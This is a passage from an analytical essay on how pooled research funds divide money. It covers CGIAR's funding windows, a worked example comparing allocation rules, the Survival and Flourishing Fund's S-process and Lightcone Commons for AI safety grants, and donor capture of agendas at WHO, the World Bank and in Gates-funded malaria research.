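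Only 35% of current partners and 24% of CGIAR's own people were satisfied or very satisfied that the reform reflected the concerns of developing countries. These figures need some caution because three-quarters of those contacted did not reply, and the panel grouped people who were "somewhat satisfied" with those who were not satisfied at all. Critics described a top-down process in which consultation had little connection with the decisions. Supporters pointed to broad consultations and to the seats that developing countries held on CGIAR's governing bodies.

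Still, the complaints suggest that although pooling takes decisions away from individual donors, the new decision-makers may be just as far from the farmers and national scientists whom the research is for. The panel's proposed remedies included a larger role for China, India, Brazil and South Africa, whose own research systems had grown, and representation for the countries that host the centres.

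### Persuading donors to share

By 2025 pooled contributions were falling, and CGIAR set up a working group to find ways of attracting more. Its final report, *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (Mendes, 2025), relied heavily on council seats as an incentive. Every funder whose weighted contributions passed a threshold would get a seat, with no limit on the number of seats, and the threshold would rise in stages until 2030. New funders could qualify by pledging money for at least three years.

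The group also wanted to review the 2% charge that CGIAR takes from all contributions for its central costs. The charge does not cover those costs, and core funding pays much of the rest. Of the untied Window 1 money that CGIAR expected for 2026, US$84.5 million was available for research programmes, and most of the other US$20 million or so was for administration, governance, and scientific advice and evaluation. A donor that pays only for its own project benefits from this central work but leaves other donors to pay most of the cost, so donors have a reason not to give core funding.

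The group had an awkward task. It was asked to find incentives that would align CGIAR's research strategies "with donors' specific priorities", and to examine using pooled money to match donors' project money, and the reverse. The Bank's evaluators had recommended abandoning a similar arrangement more than twenty years earlier. The final recommendations that Mendes set out did not include matching. But matching is tempting because the simplest way to attract money into a pool is to promise donors that it will support what they already want.

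### The budgets for 2025 and 2026

CGIAR's budget for Windows 1 and 2 fell 36%, from US$344.0 million in 2025 to US$221.1 million in 2026. The two totals cover different things, because the 2025 figure included US$32.6 million left over from the previous year and the 2026 figure included US$4.4 million for separate projects that the earlier budget had left out. New contributions are a better comparison.

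| New contributions to Windows 1 and 2 | 2025 (US$ million) | 2026 (US$ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied money for the whole portfolio | 132.7 | 104.1 | −22% |
| Earmarked money | 161.9 | 93.6 | −42% |
| 2% charge for central costs | 6.0 | 4.0 | −33% |
| Total | 300.6 | 201.7 | −33% |

The untied share rose from 44% to 52% because donors cut earmarked contributions faster than untied ones, though they gave less of both. Each column is a forecast made in the autumn before the year it covers, and the one for 2025 was too high. CGIAR later estimated that it would spend US$264.4 million that year, so the fall in actual spending from 2025 to 2026 may be nearer 16%.

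Most of CGIAR's money does not pass through these two windows. For 2025, CGIAR projected US$780 million in Window 3 and bilateral funding, far more than the roughly US$490 million implied by its expected income from the 2% charge. If the larger figure was right and also holds for 2026, donors will jointly decide how to spend about 11% of CGIAR's new money, rather than the roughly 15% estimated from the charge.

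CGIAR has partly returned to using untied money to fill gaps. For 2026, it first counted the earmarked contributions to each programme. It then used untied money to bring the gene banks up to a protected budget of US$26.5 million and to keep three supporting programmes, on training, digital technology and gender equality, at the minimum they needed. It divided the rest among the other programmes according to their projected impact, with a safeguard against large year-to-year changes.

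The gene banks kept their full budget while funding for the whole research portfolio fell sharply. Individual donors had neglected them in the 1990s, but a joint decision protected them in 2026. This is the best evidence in CGIAR's history for the steering argument, although the decision protected existing work rather than starting a new line of research.

The budget of CGIAR's main crop breeding programme fell from US$51.8 million in the original 2025 budget to US$36.0 million after a mid-year revision, and then to US$21.6 million for 2026. The last cut was 40%, compared with 19% for all the programmes together, while the climate programme's budget rose from US$12.7 million to US$16.0 million. These figures combine earmarked and untied money, so we cannot tell from them how much of the cut came from individual donors' choices and how much from the joint rule. They also exclude breeding research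 that donors fund through Window 3 or bilateral grants.

### The critique of June 2026

In June 2026 Cary Fowler and Shaun Coffey, two long-standing supporters of CGIAR, argued that it had strayed from its purpose. The Crawford Fund published their report, *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), jointly with the Food Security Leadership Council, which Fowler heads. They wanted the centres to return to raising farm productivity without damaging the environment or people's health. Instead, they wrote, CGIAR had eight science programmes, another programme for spreading innovations, three "accelerators", and five areas of impact covering 13 concepts. They saw "no basis for the prioritization of scarce resources" in this structure.

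They also criticised donors for following fashions and funding small, short-term projects. By their account, only about a third of CGIAR's money went to the network as a whole or to established initiatives within it. The pooled share was smaller still, because that third includes money for which a donor chose the initiative.

Fowler and Coffey asked each donor to give at least 75% of its regular research contributions as general support. A donor could meet this target by giving everything to a single favourite centre, so the proposal is for flexible money, not necessarily joint decisions. Fowler and Coffey also wanted to shrink CGIAR's central organisation to a small coordinating team and let the centres lead. In 2003, Hayami and colleagues had wanted almost the opposite, a stronger central organisation with scientists setting a common strategy. Both groups thought earmarking did harm, but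 they disagreed about who should decide how to spend money that wasn't earmarked.

Earmarking alone is unlikely to explain the long list of goals, because CGIAR's council approved the research portfolio as a whole. A council can settle a disagreement by including every member's priorities, particularly if it needs the members to keep contributing. Joint decisions at CGIAR seem to have added subjects more often than they narrowed the field, contrary to the entrenchment argument. Adding subjects also makes it hard to concentrate money on a neglected one.

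### How much earmarking explains

The Bank's switch to matching grants comes closest to a test of whether funding rules change what gets studied, because one large donor changed its rule abruptly while its own money remained free of earmarks. Among the effects of matching, the World Bank evaluators listed a fall in funding of 3.3% a year after inflation for the five centres that specialised in particular crops and other commodities. But they measured the fall from 1992, two years before the Bank changed its rule, so the figure does not show whether the decline began only after the change. The change also came during a financial crisis, soon after CGIAR had taken on several new centres, and at about the time Serageldin widened the research agenda. Any of these could have reduced the money for the older centres.

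Earmarking probably strengthened a shift that began for other reasons. Experts had recommended broader research before most of the earmarks arrived, and the damage to soils and water was real. Public opinion in donor countries then made environmental projects easier to fund than breeding, and the Bank matched whatever the other donors chose to fund. Without earmarks, CGIAR might have moved in the same direction more slowly, and its scientific advisers would have had more power to limit the shift.

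The effect on shared costs is easier to establish. Few donors want to earmark money for storing seeds or running an organisation, so core funding has to cover these costs, and the gene banks deteriorated when it was scarce. The World Bank's contribution was entirely unearmarked both before and after 1994, but only the earlier rule for dividing it directed it to work that other donors had underfunded. A donor that wants to know whether its core funding will reach neglected research should therefore ask how the fund divides it.

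## How the rule for dividing the money decides what gets funded

The second premise of the steering argument is that a pool's decision rule sends money to neglected problems. The World Bank's switch from filling gaps to matching suggests that only some rules do this. An invented example shows how much the results can differ.

Suppose there are three research problems, P, Q and N. Funders outside the pool spend US$150 million on P, US$40 million on Q and US$10 million on N. Three donors then create a pool of US$100 million, with A giving US$50 million, B US$30 million and C US$20 million. On its own, A would spend 70% of its money on P, 20% on Q and 10% on N. B would choose 50%, 40% and 10%, and C would choose 20%, 20% and 60%. The donors have also agreed on a target for total spending, inside and outside the pool, of 40% for P, 30% for Q and 30% for N. N is the neglected problem because it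 gets 5% of outside spending, well below its target.

| How the donors divide their US$100 million | P | Q | N | N's share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with no pool | 54 | 26 | 20 | 10% |
| Matching outside funders | 75 | 20 | 5 | 5% |
| Averaging, weighted by contribution | 54 | 26 | 20 | 10% |
| Averaging, with equal weights | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 12% |
| One vote each for a single theme | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
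| Filling gaps | 0 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 24% |

Under the matching rule, N gets 5% of the pool because it had 5% of the outside money. Its share of all spending stays at 5%, and it receives US$15 million less than it would have if the donors had never pooled their money.

If the fund averages the donors' preferred splits in proportion to their contributions, N gets 5 million from A's share, 3 million from B's and 12 million from C's. That total of 20 million is what the three would have spent on N separately. Weighting the donors equally raises it to almost 27 million, because C supplies a fifth of the money but its preferred split now counts for a third of the average.

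If each donor has one vote and the pool funds only the winning theme, P wins with votes from A and B, and N gets nothing despite C's vote. Weighting the votes by contribution would not change the result, since P would then win by 80 to 20.

The gap-filling rule applies the target shares to total spending, which will be US$300 million, so P should have 120 million and Q and N 90 million each. P already has more than that. Q is 50 million short and N is 80 million short, so N gets 80/130 of the pool, or about US$61.5 million.

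The donors' opinions and contributions are the same in every row. Pooling by itself moves no money towards N, and under two of the rules N gets less than it would without a pool.

### What gap-filling needs

Gap-filling works best for N in the example, but it requires the most from the donors because they first have to agree on a target. The result is sensitive to that target. If they had agreed on 50% for P, 30% for Q and 20% for N, the pool would have given N US$50 million.

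They also need to know what everyone else spends, which is difficult in AI safety because companies do much of the work in-house. If companies in the example were spending another US$40 million on N without publishing the figure, N's correct share of the pool would be about US$46 million, and Q would be the problem furthest from its target.

A pool that fills gaps also has to keep donors who would rather spend their money elsewhere. A wanted 70% of its money to go to P, but none of it does. If A leaves the pool and spends its US$50 million as it likes, total spending on N falls from about US$71.5 million to US$47.6 million, even though B and C still fill gaps with what remains. The donors with the most conventional tastes have the most reason to leave. The World Bank did not face this problem as donor of last resort because it used its own money.

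Outside funders also respond to how the pool divides its money. Suppose they notice that the pool is funding N and move their US$10 million from N to P. The pool then raises its spending on N, but only from US$61.5 million to US$64.3 million, and it takes the difference from Q. A pool large enough to close every gap would replace the whole US$10 million, so outside funders could abandon N without reducing its total funding. Donors know about this incentive. In charitable funding "everyone wants to be last", according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, because a donor who lets others pay first has more left for the causes only it cares about.

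Matching creates the opposite incentive. In the example, an outside funder who added US$10 million to N would attract about US$4.5 million more from the pool. Matching is therefore a reasonable way to increase total funding but a poor way to help a problem that starts with few supporters.

### Reserved shares and individual discretion

Donors who cannot agree on a full set of targets may still agree to set some money aside. If A, B and C reserved US$25 million for N and averaged their preferences over the remaining 75 million, N would get another 15 million, for a total of 40 million, assuming they didn't adjust for the reserved money. But together they wanted N to have US$20 million. If they decide that the reserved money more than covers this, they will put the rest into P and Q, and N will get 25 million. A reserved share guarantees a minimum but may do little more.

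The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses reserved shares. It organises grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a great deal of AI safety work. For 2026 it planned to distribute US$20–40 million and reserve half for special purposes. Two tracks of US$2–4 million each would cover "freedom" (avoiding concentrations of authority) and "fairness" (using AI to help people with little power). Three separate rounds of the same size would cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organisers wanted these themed rounds to reach work that earlier rounds might not have supported. They had reason to expect that such work existed, because about US$29 million of the US$34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

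The reserved amounts did not hold in 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first published results for the two special tracks alongside its main one. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that SFF expected each special track to recommend US$2–4 million. Members of the freedom track recommended US$13.99 million, and members of the fairness track recommended US$1.8 million. Members of every track could support any eligible application, and they often supported applications outside their own track's theme. The 2026 themed rounds are stricter, because each has its own reviewers, who see only the applications for that theme.

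A fund can also let a minority act by giving one person a budget. A programme director picks a subject, looks for people who could work on it and funds them without asking a committee to approve every choice. DARPA, the US defence research agency, relies on programme managers who work roughly this way. A proposal can then get funded even if most reviewers dislike it, but the choice of director becomes very important. A director who thinks like C would send much more money to N than any vote of the three donors would, while one who thinks like A would send less than C could have spent alone.

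SFF gives a smaller version of this power to "speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects. A speculator can approve a quick grant before the main round begins. That grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. The main reviewers can add other applications, but rarely do. So an unusual project needs only one enthusiastic speculator to be considered in the main round, but without one it probably won't be.

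### The S-process, step by step

SFF's main rounds use a method called the S-process, where S stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the method lets reviewers and funders see where the money would go under many different divisions of responsibility before anyone commits to one.

1. The organisers choose a group of reviewers, called recommenders. There were six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in 2025.
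2. For each application, a recommender draws a curve of how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve normally slopes down, because a group's first US$50,000 tends to matter more than its tenth.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software takes the recommenders in turn. At each turn it moves some of that person's money to whichever application now ranks highest on their curves.
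5. The recommenders look at the result, vote on which applications to discuss, change their curves and run the software again. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting.
6. The funder can adjust the amounts, and remains free to make other grants.

The fourth step protects unusual projects. Suppose five recommenders direct US$20,000 each. All of them value the first dollar for project Y at 6 points. One values the first dollar for project X at 10, and the other four think X is worthless. For both projects, the value of a further dollar falls steadily to zero at US$200,000. After X's supporter has put all her money into it, she still values a further dollar there at 9 points, more than the 6 she gives Y, so X gets US$20,000 and Y gets US$80,000. If the software had averaged the five curves first, X would have started at 2 points. Y would still have been worth 3 points after taking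 the entire US$100,000, so X would have received nothing.

Under the S-process, however, a neglected problem gains only if somebody with a budget cares about it. If A, B and C used this method to spend their contributions, each would direct its own money, and N would get close to the US$20 million it gets from averaging by contribution. A and B could not outvote C, but C would have no more influence than its money already gave it.

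The method also depends on recommenders having time to form their own views. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had more than 200 applications and that the organisers expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He had spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications. Recommenders this short of time may well favour applicants they already know.

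In 2025 Tallinn was the only funder, so the S-process let one donor share decisions among advisers and was not a pooled fund in the full sense. The 2023 round had a second funder, the Future of Life Institute, which gave about US$1.5 million to four organisations, but neither donor gave up control. For example, Tallinn gave US$1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although the process had recommended US$223,000.

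The 2025 round also included a form of matching. Applicants could take some of their money as a pledge that Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too, and the software raised the scores of applicants who agreed to this. These pledges made up US$9.7 million of the US$34.33 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had to raise US$1.39 million elsewhere to collect the full US$1.61 million that the round recommended for it. SFF hoped that pledges would bring in a wider range of donors and make organisations less dependent on any one of them. But a group that no other donor supports cannot collect on a pledge, so the pledges work against the S-process's openness to groups that only a few people favour.

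### Lightcone Commons: sharing the cost but not the decision

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the method to many donors at once. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expected the first round to distribute US$15–25 million, with further rounds every three months. Tallinn offered US$10 million if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was to give about US$5 million, and the rest would come from two specialised funds and several smaller or anonymous donors. The platform has since chosen its first grants.

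Each funder ranks the projects it wants to support, with an amount for each, or lists evaluators whose judgement it wants to follow. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. In Habryka's example, one funder wants a project to receive up to US$100,000 and another wants it to receive up to US$150,000. They share the first US$100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining US$50,000 alone. If their budgets are equal, the first pays US$50,000 in total and the second pays US$100,000.

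No funder can veto another's grant. Before a round closes, any funder can change their amounts or leave, and the others can respond. The round ends when every funder has approved their own final list. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who misses that deadline from later rounds.

Unlike donors to CGIAR's Window 1, who are bound by the council's decisions, funders on Lightcone Commons pay only for what they have chosen, directly or through an evaluator. A therefore has no reason to leave, but the platform also has no way to move A's money to N. In the earlier example, N would again end up with about US$20 million.

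It could still help N indirectly. Funders who share the cost of a popular project no longer have to wait for somebody else to pay, and each has money left over. In Habryka's example, the less keen funder would have paid up to US$100,000 alone and now pays half. Whether the savings reach neglected work depends on what comes next on each funder's list. If the funders have similar lists, the money will go to the next popular project.

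Tallinn's condition is also a kind of matching, but he matched only the other funders' total. That gives other donors a reason to join without requiring his money to go to the projects they choose.

The platform also lets a funder give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately and alone. If a grantor gives a project US$10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first US$10,000 the round allocates to the project refills the grantor's budget. Grantors who spot good projects early can therefore keep giving, while those whose choices nobody else supports run out of money unless a funder adds more. This encourages grantors to look for projects that other people will come to like, which are not necessarily neglected ones.

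A donor can also set up a themed fund on the platform. The research non-profit Ought sponsors one for work on epistemics, or how people form accurate beliefs, and every application to it also enters the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. This earmarks the donor's money, but other funders can still pay for the same applicants.

### Whether the rules fund different things in practice

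The results in the worked example follow from arithmetic. There is little evidence from real grants, and the best of it comes from the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Alongside its human reviewers' recommendations, SFF ran a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocated US$3.58 million according to the average of all twelve people's curves. SFF published these allocations next to those of each track.

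The averaged recommender gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grants in the table. Thirty-three of the grants had support from only one track, and the averaged recommender gave nothing to 30 of those, which together received US$4.5 million. The freedom track recommended US$1.56 million for MIRI, but the averaged recommender gave it nothing. The averaged recommender gave its largest amount, US$676,000, to the research organisation FAR.AI, although no track gave FAR.AI more than US$170,000. This is the pattern one would expect if averaging favours groups that many people rate fairly well over groups that a few people rate very highly.

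Other things besides averaging affected this comparison, however. The averaged recommender had about a tenth of the money, so it was bound to leave many applicants out. It also took turns with the other recommenders in the same round. If an enthusiast had already given MIRI most of what it could use, more money for MIRI would have ranked low in the average, whatever the twelve people thought of MIRI at the start. FAR.AI had also accepted a matching pledge that required US$4 from other donors for every dollar, which raised its score.

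A comparison from 2023 mainly shows the effect of changing the reviewers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran at the same time, drew similar pools of applicants, and had Tallinn as their largest funder. Of the 33 organisations that SFF recommended for Tallinn's money, ten also received a Lightspeed grant. But SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed had finished, partly to avoid funding the same work twice, so some of the difference in which organisations got funded was deliberate.

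SFF could run a much better test with data it already has. Its software keeps every recommender's curves, and SFF has used them to work out where an extra US$5 million or US$15 million would have gone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received another US$220,000 in the first case and US$1.21 million in the second. Allocating the whole 2025 budget according to the averaged curves would show how a different rule divides the same money, given the same opinions. It would not show how people in a real fund might change their curves if they knew the rule in advance.

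## When donors take over the agenda

A rule for dividing money binds a donor only as long as the donor accepts the result. The entrenchment argument assumes that the largest donors set the priorities, and they could do so under almost any rule if the fund cannot afford to lose them. But a fund may do what its largest donor wants without being under that donor's control.

### Influence, persuasion and capture

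Agenda capture is control of research priorities by some funders against the fund's stated purpose or its own procedure for setting priorities. Suppose a research council votes to double its spending on vaccines, as its largest donor had hoped. The donor may have persuaded the other members with good evidence that vaccines would save the most lives. It may have offered extra money on condition that the council spend it on vaccines, and the council may have openly accepted. This is ordinary donor influence, and some of it is unavoidable in any fund that depends on voluntary contributions. Or the donor may have threatened in private to stop paying unless the managers set aside the scientific advisers' ranking. Only the threat would be agenda capture, but the council's minutes might look the same in all three cases.

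Outsiders therefore have to look for signs of capture, such as managers repeatedly overruling their scientific advisers in favour of what a donor wants, as CGIAR's chairman arguably did in the 1990s. But advisers can be wrong, and a board that never overruled them would leave the agenda to a small group of specialists.

Priorities that change when a donor arrives, leaves or changes its mind are also suspicious if neither the science nor the need has changed. When a donor leaves, the work it paid for usually shrinks anyway, so a change in how the organisation spends the remaining donors' money is better evidence of donor influence.

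Avoided subjects are the hardest sign to detect, because nobody records the proposals that scientists decided not to write. Comparing an organisation with similar ones that don't take the donor's money may show a gap in what it studies, and internal documents may show whether anyone intended that gap.

### Paying an organisation that the donor cannot watch

In a principal–agent relation, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act on its behalf but cannot fully observe what the agent does. A donor to a health agency sees results, such as a fall in deaths, which depend partly on the agency's work and partly on wars, harvests and other agencies. If the donor pays by results, it may reward luck. It could monitor the agency more closely, but that costs money, and at some point the expense cancels out the advantage of delegating the work.

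Sridhar and Woods use this theory in *Trojan Multilateralism* to ask how far rich governments can control WHO and the World Bank. A donor can sharpen the agency's incentives, learn more of what its staff know, or monitor them more closely. All three are harder when an agency has many principals. If one government could set the incentives alone, the others would have less reason to take part. WHO and the World Bank therefore give their staff some independence, and WHO's members owe contributions to its core budget regardless of how well it performs.

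These protections are weaker than they look because a large member can refuse to pay. The United States withheld part of its WHO dues in the 1980s and 1990s. Clinton and Sridhar report that most observers took this as a protest against WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed. WHO's main sanction is suspending a member's vote, which it rarely does.

A donor can change a whole institution by threatening to withhold money from one part of it. The International Development Association (IDA), the arm of the World Bank that makes cheap loans to the poorest countries, is a kind of pooled fund that governments refill every few years. According to Sridhar and Woods, the United States used the negotiations over these refills to demand changes across the whole Bank. In the late 1970s the Bank had to promise not to lend to Vietnam to save one round of contributions. In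 1993, under pressure from Congress, the United States tied its support to the creation of an independent panel to investigate the Bank's decisions. Yet IDA made only about a quarter of the Bank's loans, and in 1998 the United States supplied only 20.8% of IDA's donor money.

Excluding a country to satisfy one member comes close to capture. The inspection panel is harder to classify, because the United States used the same kind of pressure to make the Bank more accountable to all its members. How a donor gets its way doesn't determine whether the result is good.

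Clinton and Sridhar found little evidence that donors had gained more control over how the Bank divided its core lending. Both findings could be right, because a study of broad spending patterns would probably miss the exclusion of one country. Together, the findings suggest that threats work better on single decisions than on a whole budget.

### Multi-bi financing and Trojan multilateralism

A donor can redirect a budget without making threats by earmarking its money. Sridhar calls this "multi-bi" financing. Multilateral money goes to a body that several governments run, and bilateral money goes from one government or institution to another. Multi-bi money goes through a multilateral body, but the donor specifies how to use it.

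WHO's two-year budget grew from US$1.647 billion in 1998–99 to US$4.227 billion in 2008–09, while the share from voluntary contributions rose from 48.8% to 77.3%. By these figures, the regular budget, which member states control jointly, rose by about 14% before adjusting for inflation, from US$843 million to US$960 million. Voluntary money quadrupled, from about US$804 million to US$3.27 billion. So donors gained influence mostly by adding money under their own control, rather than by taking over money that member states already controlled jointly.

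World Bank trust funds for health grew from US$95 million in 2003–04 to US$2.4 billion in 2006–07, almost as much as the Bank's US$2.8 billion in core health funding. The trust funds were largely for particular diseases, whereas the core budget in 2005 gave 34% to health systems, 22% to water and sanitation, and 15% to infectious disease.

Sridhar and Woods call the growth of such money "Trojan multilateralism" because the money looks like support for a joint institution but brings one donor's goals with it. *Earmarking for global health* (Winters and Sridhar, 2017) reports that major donors described trust funds as a way to bypass the Bank's system for allocating money and to influence its priorities. The Bank's board has to approve core loans but usually does not have to approve trust-fund proposals.

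The World Bank figures are weaker evidence of donor control than they appear, because "trust fund" covers very different arrangements. Most of the Bank's ordinary trust funds have a single donor. Sridhar also counts the Global Fund, which received 35% of all trust fund contributions in 2008. The Bank holds the Global Fund's money, but the fund's own board decides how to spend it. Some of the growth in trust funds therefore came from pooled funding.

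Earmarked money can also reach neglected work. Winters and Sridhar describe a trust fund for bird flu that raised US$126 million between 2006 and 2013. It gave some of this money to countries that had not made flu control a priority, even though an outbreak there could have threatened everyone else. The Bank's normal system works country by country and is poorly suited to dangers that cross borders.

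Sridhar and Woods also found that donors' control had limits. WHO's staff still knew more than any one government, partly because the director-general appoints the agency's expert panels and receives their reports. Monitoring also remained difficult because WHO's six regional directors owe their posts mainly to the countries of their region and choose their own staff, which makes tight control of policy and budgets impossible in practice. A donor could direct money to a disease more easily than it could control how the staff used it. The staff's independence may not help neglected problems, since staff have preferences of their own.

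The newer pooled funds give their managers less discretion. At Gavi and the Global Fund, independent experts advise the boards directly on which proposals to support. Both funds also publish more about their finances. When the British government reviewed 43 multilateral organisations in 2011, it rated only two as strong on transparency and accountability, and both were global funds. This openness benefits the public, but a large donor can also use the information to direct a fund more closely.

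### How much of WHO's money donors earmark now

Donors earmarked 93% of their voluntary contributions to WHO in 2014–15, according to Clinton and Sridhar, and the share has fallen only slightly since. In 2024, just under 10% of the money donors gave to WHO's main budget was fully or highly flexible (US$277.3 million of US$2,855.6 million), according to WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025). The table shows six large contributors.

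| Contributor, 2024 | Voluntary contributions (US$ million) | Fully or highly flexible (US$ million) | Flexible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 447.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gates Foundation | 320.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Gavi | 257.8 | 0 | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 239.6 | 189.3 | 79% |
| Germany | 161.1 | 18.8 | 12% |
| European Commission | 151.1 | 0 | 0% |
| All donors | 2,855.6 | 277.3 | 10% |

The United Kingdom supplied more than two-thirds of the flexible money. Without its contributions, the flexible share would have been about 3%. As Gavi's entry in the table shows, a pooled fund can also be an earmarking donor. Gavi's board controls the fund's money jointly, but it specifies how WHO can use the money it receives.

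The effects are visible in WHO's base budget, which covers its regular programmes but not polio eradication or emergency appeals. In January 2025, WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) estimated that 60% of that budget would depend on highly earmarked contributions. By the end of 2025 donors had supplied 96% of the base budget, but some programmes and offices were short of money, according to WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results. Managers could not move the earmarked money to them. Some members had also failed to pay their dues, so WHO had to withdraw flexible money from its programmes to cover the gap.

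As the United States was leaving, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from US$5.3 billion to US$4.2 billion. By February 2026 it had raised about 85% of its core budget. PINA's *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (2026) quotes WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that "pockets of poverty" remained in priority areas such as emergency preparedness and antimicrobial resistance (microbes' ability to survive the drugs used against them).

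This is probably not capture, since WHO accepts earmarks openly and no donor needs to have decided that antimicrobial resistance should be underfunded. Each donor can choose a worthy cause and leave the rest to the others. The outcome can still resemble capture, because the members jointly approve a set of priorities and the donors' separate choices then determine which of them get money. Restricted funding at CGIAR had much the same effect on the gene banks.

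Member states are trying to correct this by raising their assessed contributions, the compulsory dues that are not earmarked for particular uses. Alabingo's *2026-2027 Budget* reports that these dues covered 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21 and that members have agreed to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. Tedros said WHO would be far worse off in 2026 without the increases already in place.

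The American departure also offers a test of whether large payers have influence even without earmarks, as the entrenchment argument requires. China is now the largest payer of assessed contributions but gives little voluntarily, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). It cannot earmark its assessed contributions. If WHO's priorities move towards China's preferences over the next few years, that would suggest that large payers do have such influence. If they do not, earmarking probably matters more than the size of a contribution.

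WHO's accounts contain little information about research. In 2024 donors gave its two special research programmes, on human reproduction and tropical diseases, US$51.6 million in total, equal to less than 2% of voluntary contributions to the main budget. The 2008 dispute over malaria bears more directly on what scientists study.

### The malaria dispute

In a memo that became public in February 2008, Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, complained that the Gates Foundation's money had left many leading malaria scientists "locked up in a 'cartel'" (Fierce Biotech, *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*). Kochi argued that because their grants were linked, the scientists had an interest in protecting one another's work, and that independent opinions had become difficult to get. He also feared that the foundation's dominance could end WHO's role in making malaria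 policy (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation*, 2008). The foundation rejected his argument.

The Gates Foundation was a dominant funder of malaria research. *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (The Pharma Letter, 2008) reported that the foundation had spent about US$1.2 billion on this research since 2000, compared with an average of US$84 million a year in the 1990s, apparently from all funders together.

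Kochi was not impartial. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that he could be defending WHO's authority in a turf war, but added that he might still be right. He also disagreed with the foundation about how to fight malaria. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), the foundation wanted to eradicate the disease, which few experts thought possible within decades, while Kochi preferred to spend more on mosquito nets.

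The foundation's 2007 call to eradicate malaria seems to have changed what scientists worked on. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes a new emphasis on vaccines that stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria. A vaccinated person can still fall ill, but mosquitoes that bite that person will not infect anyone else. Researchers were also looking for a pill that would cure malaria and block its spread.

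A vaccine that mainly protects other people is hard to sell, so research on it may have been neglected. If so, the episode supports both rival arguments. One large donor changed the agenda by announcing a goal, and may have moved the field away from what most experts favoured at the time. A joint board of cautious specialists might never have made that change.

Others criticised where the foundation's money went. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, examined 1,094 grants worth US$8.95 billion and found that 20 organisations received 65% of the money. Some of the foundation's malaria grantees objected in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that McCoy and colleagues had counted only the direct recipients and had missed organisations, including some in developing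 countries, to which those recipients passed money on. Their objection to the figure is fair, but their letter cannot settle Kochi's complaint, because he had predicted that grantees would defend the work they shared. A better test would give the same malaria studies to grantees and to scientists without Gates money, and compare their reviews.

The evidence suggests that the foundation strongly influenced malaria research, but it doesn't prove capture. Capture could have occurred where the foundation's money affected decisions that belonged to others, such as peer review or WHO's policy recommendations, but not in its own grantmaking, where it had no joint procedure to violate. Kochi made an allegation about those outside decisions in his memo, but he was one of the parties involved.

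### Which questions companies pay for

Companies have more obvious reasons than foundations to favour some research questions over others. Alice Fabbri and colleagues collected 36 articles on how corporate sponsors affect research agendas. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the results.

Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor or analysed what companies funded. They showed that companies tend to support research on products and activities they can sell. Drug and device makers fund studies of drugs and devices. Food companies fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, more than studies of whole diets.

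Another seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then spread those agendas through conferences, committees and joint projects with outsiders. These studies are the most useful for detecting capture because they show what the sponsors intended. But they cover industries with an unusually strong interest in hiding harm, so they may not be typical.

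In the remaining ten articles, researchers described their experience. Industry funding tended to accompany a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should help set the agenda, and their views largely depended on whether they accepted company money.

Research funded by companies can neglect some subjects. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues in which 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to Mars had published enough detail to be included in the analysis. The article also cites a 2006 overview of company-funded clinical trials, most of which compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own products or a different dose of the same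 drug. Doctors and patients would often rather know whether a drug works better than a competitor's.

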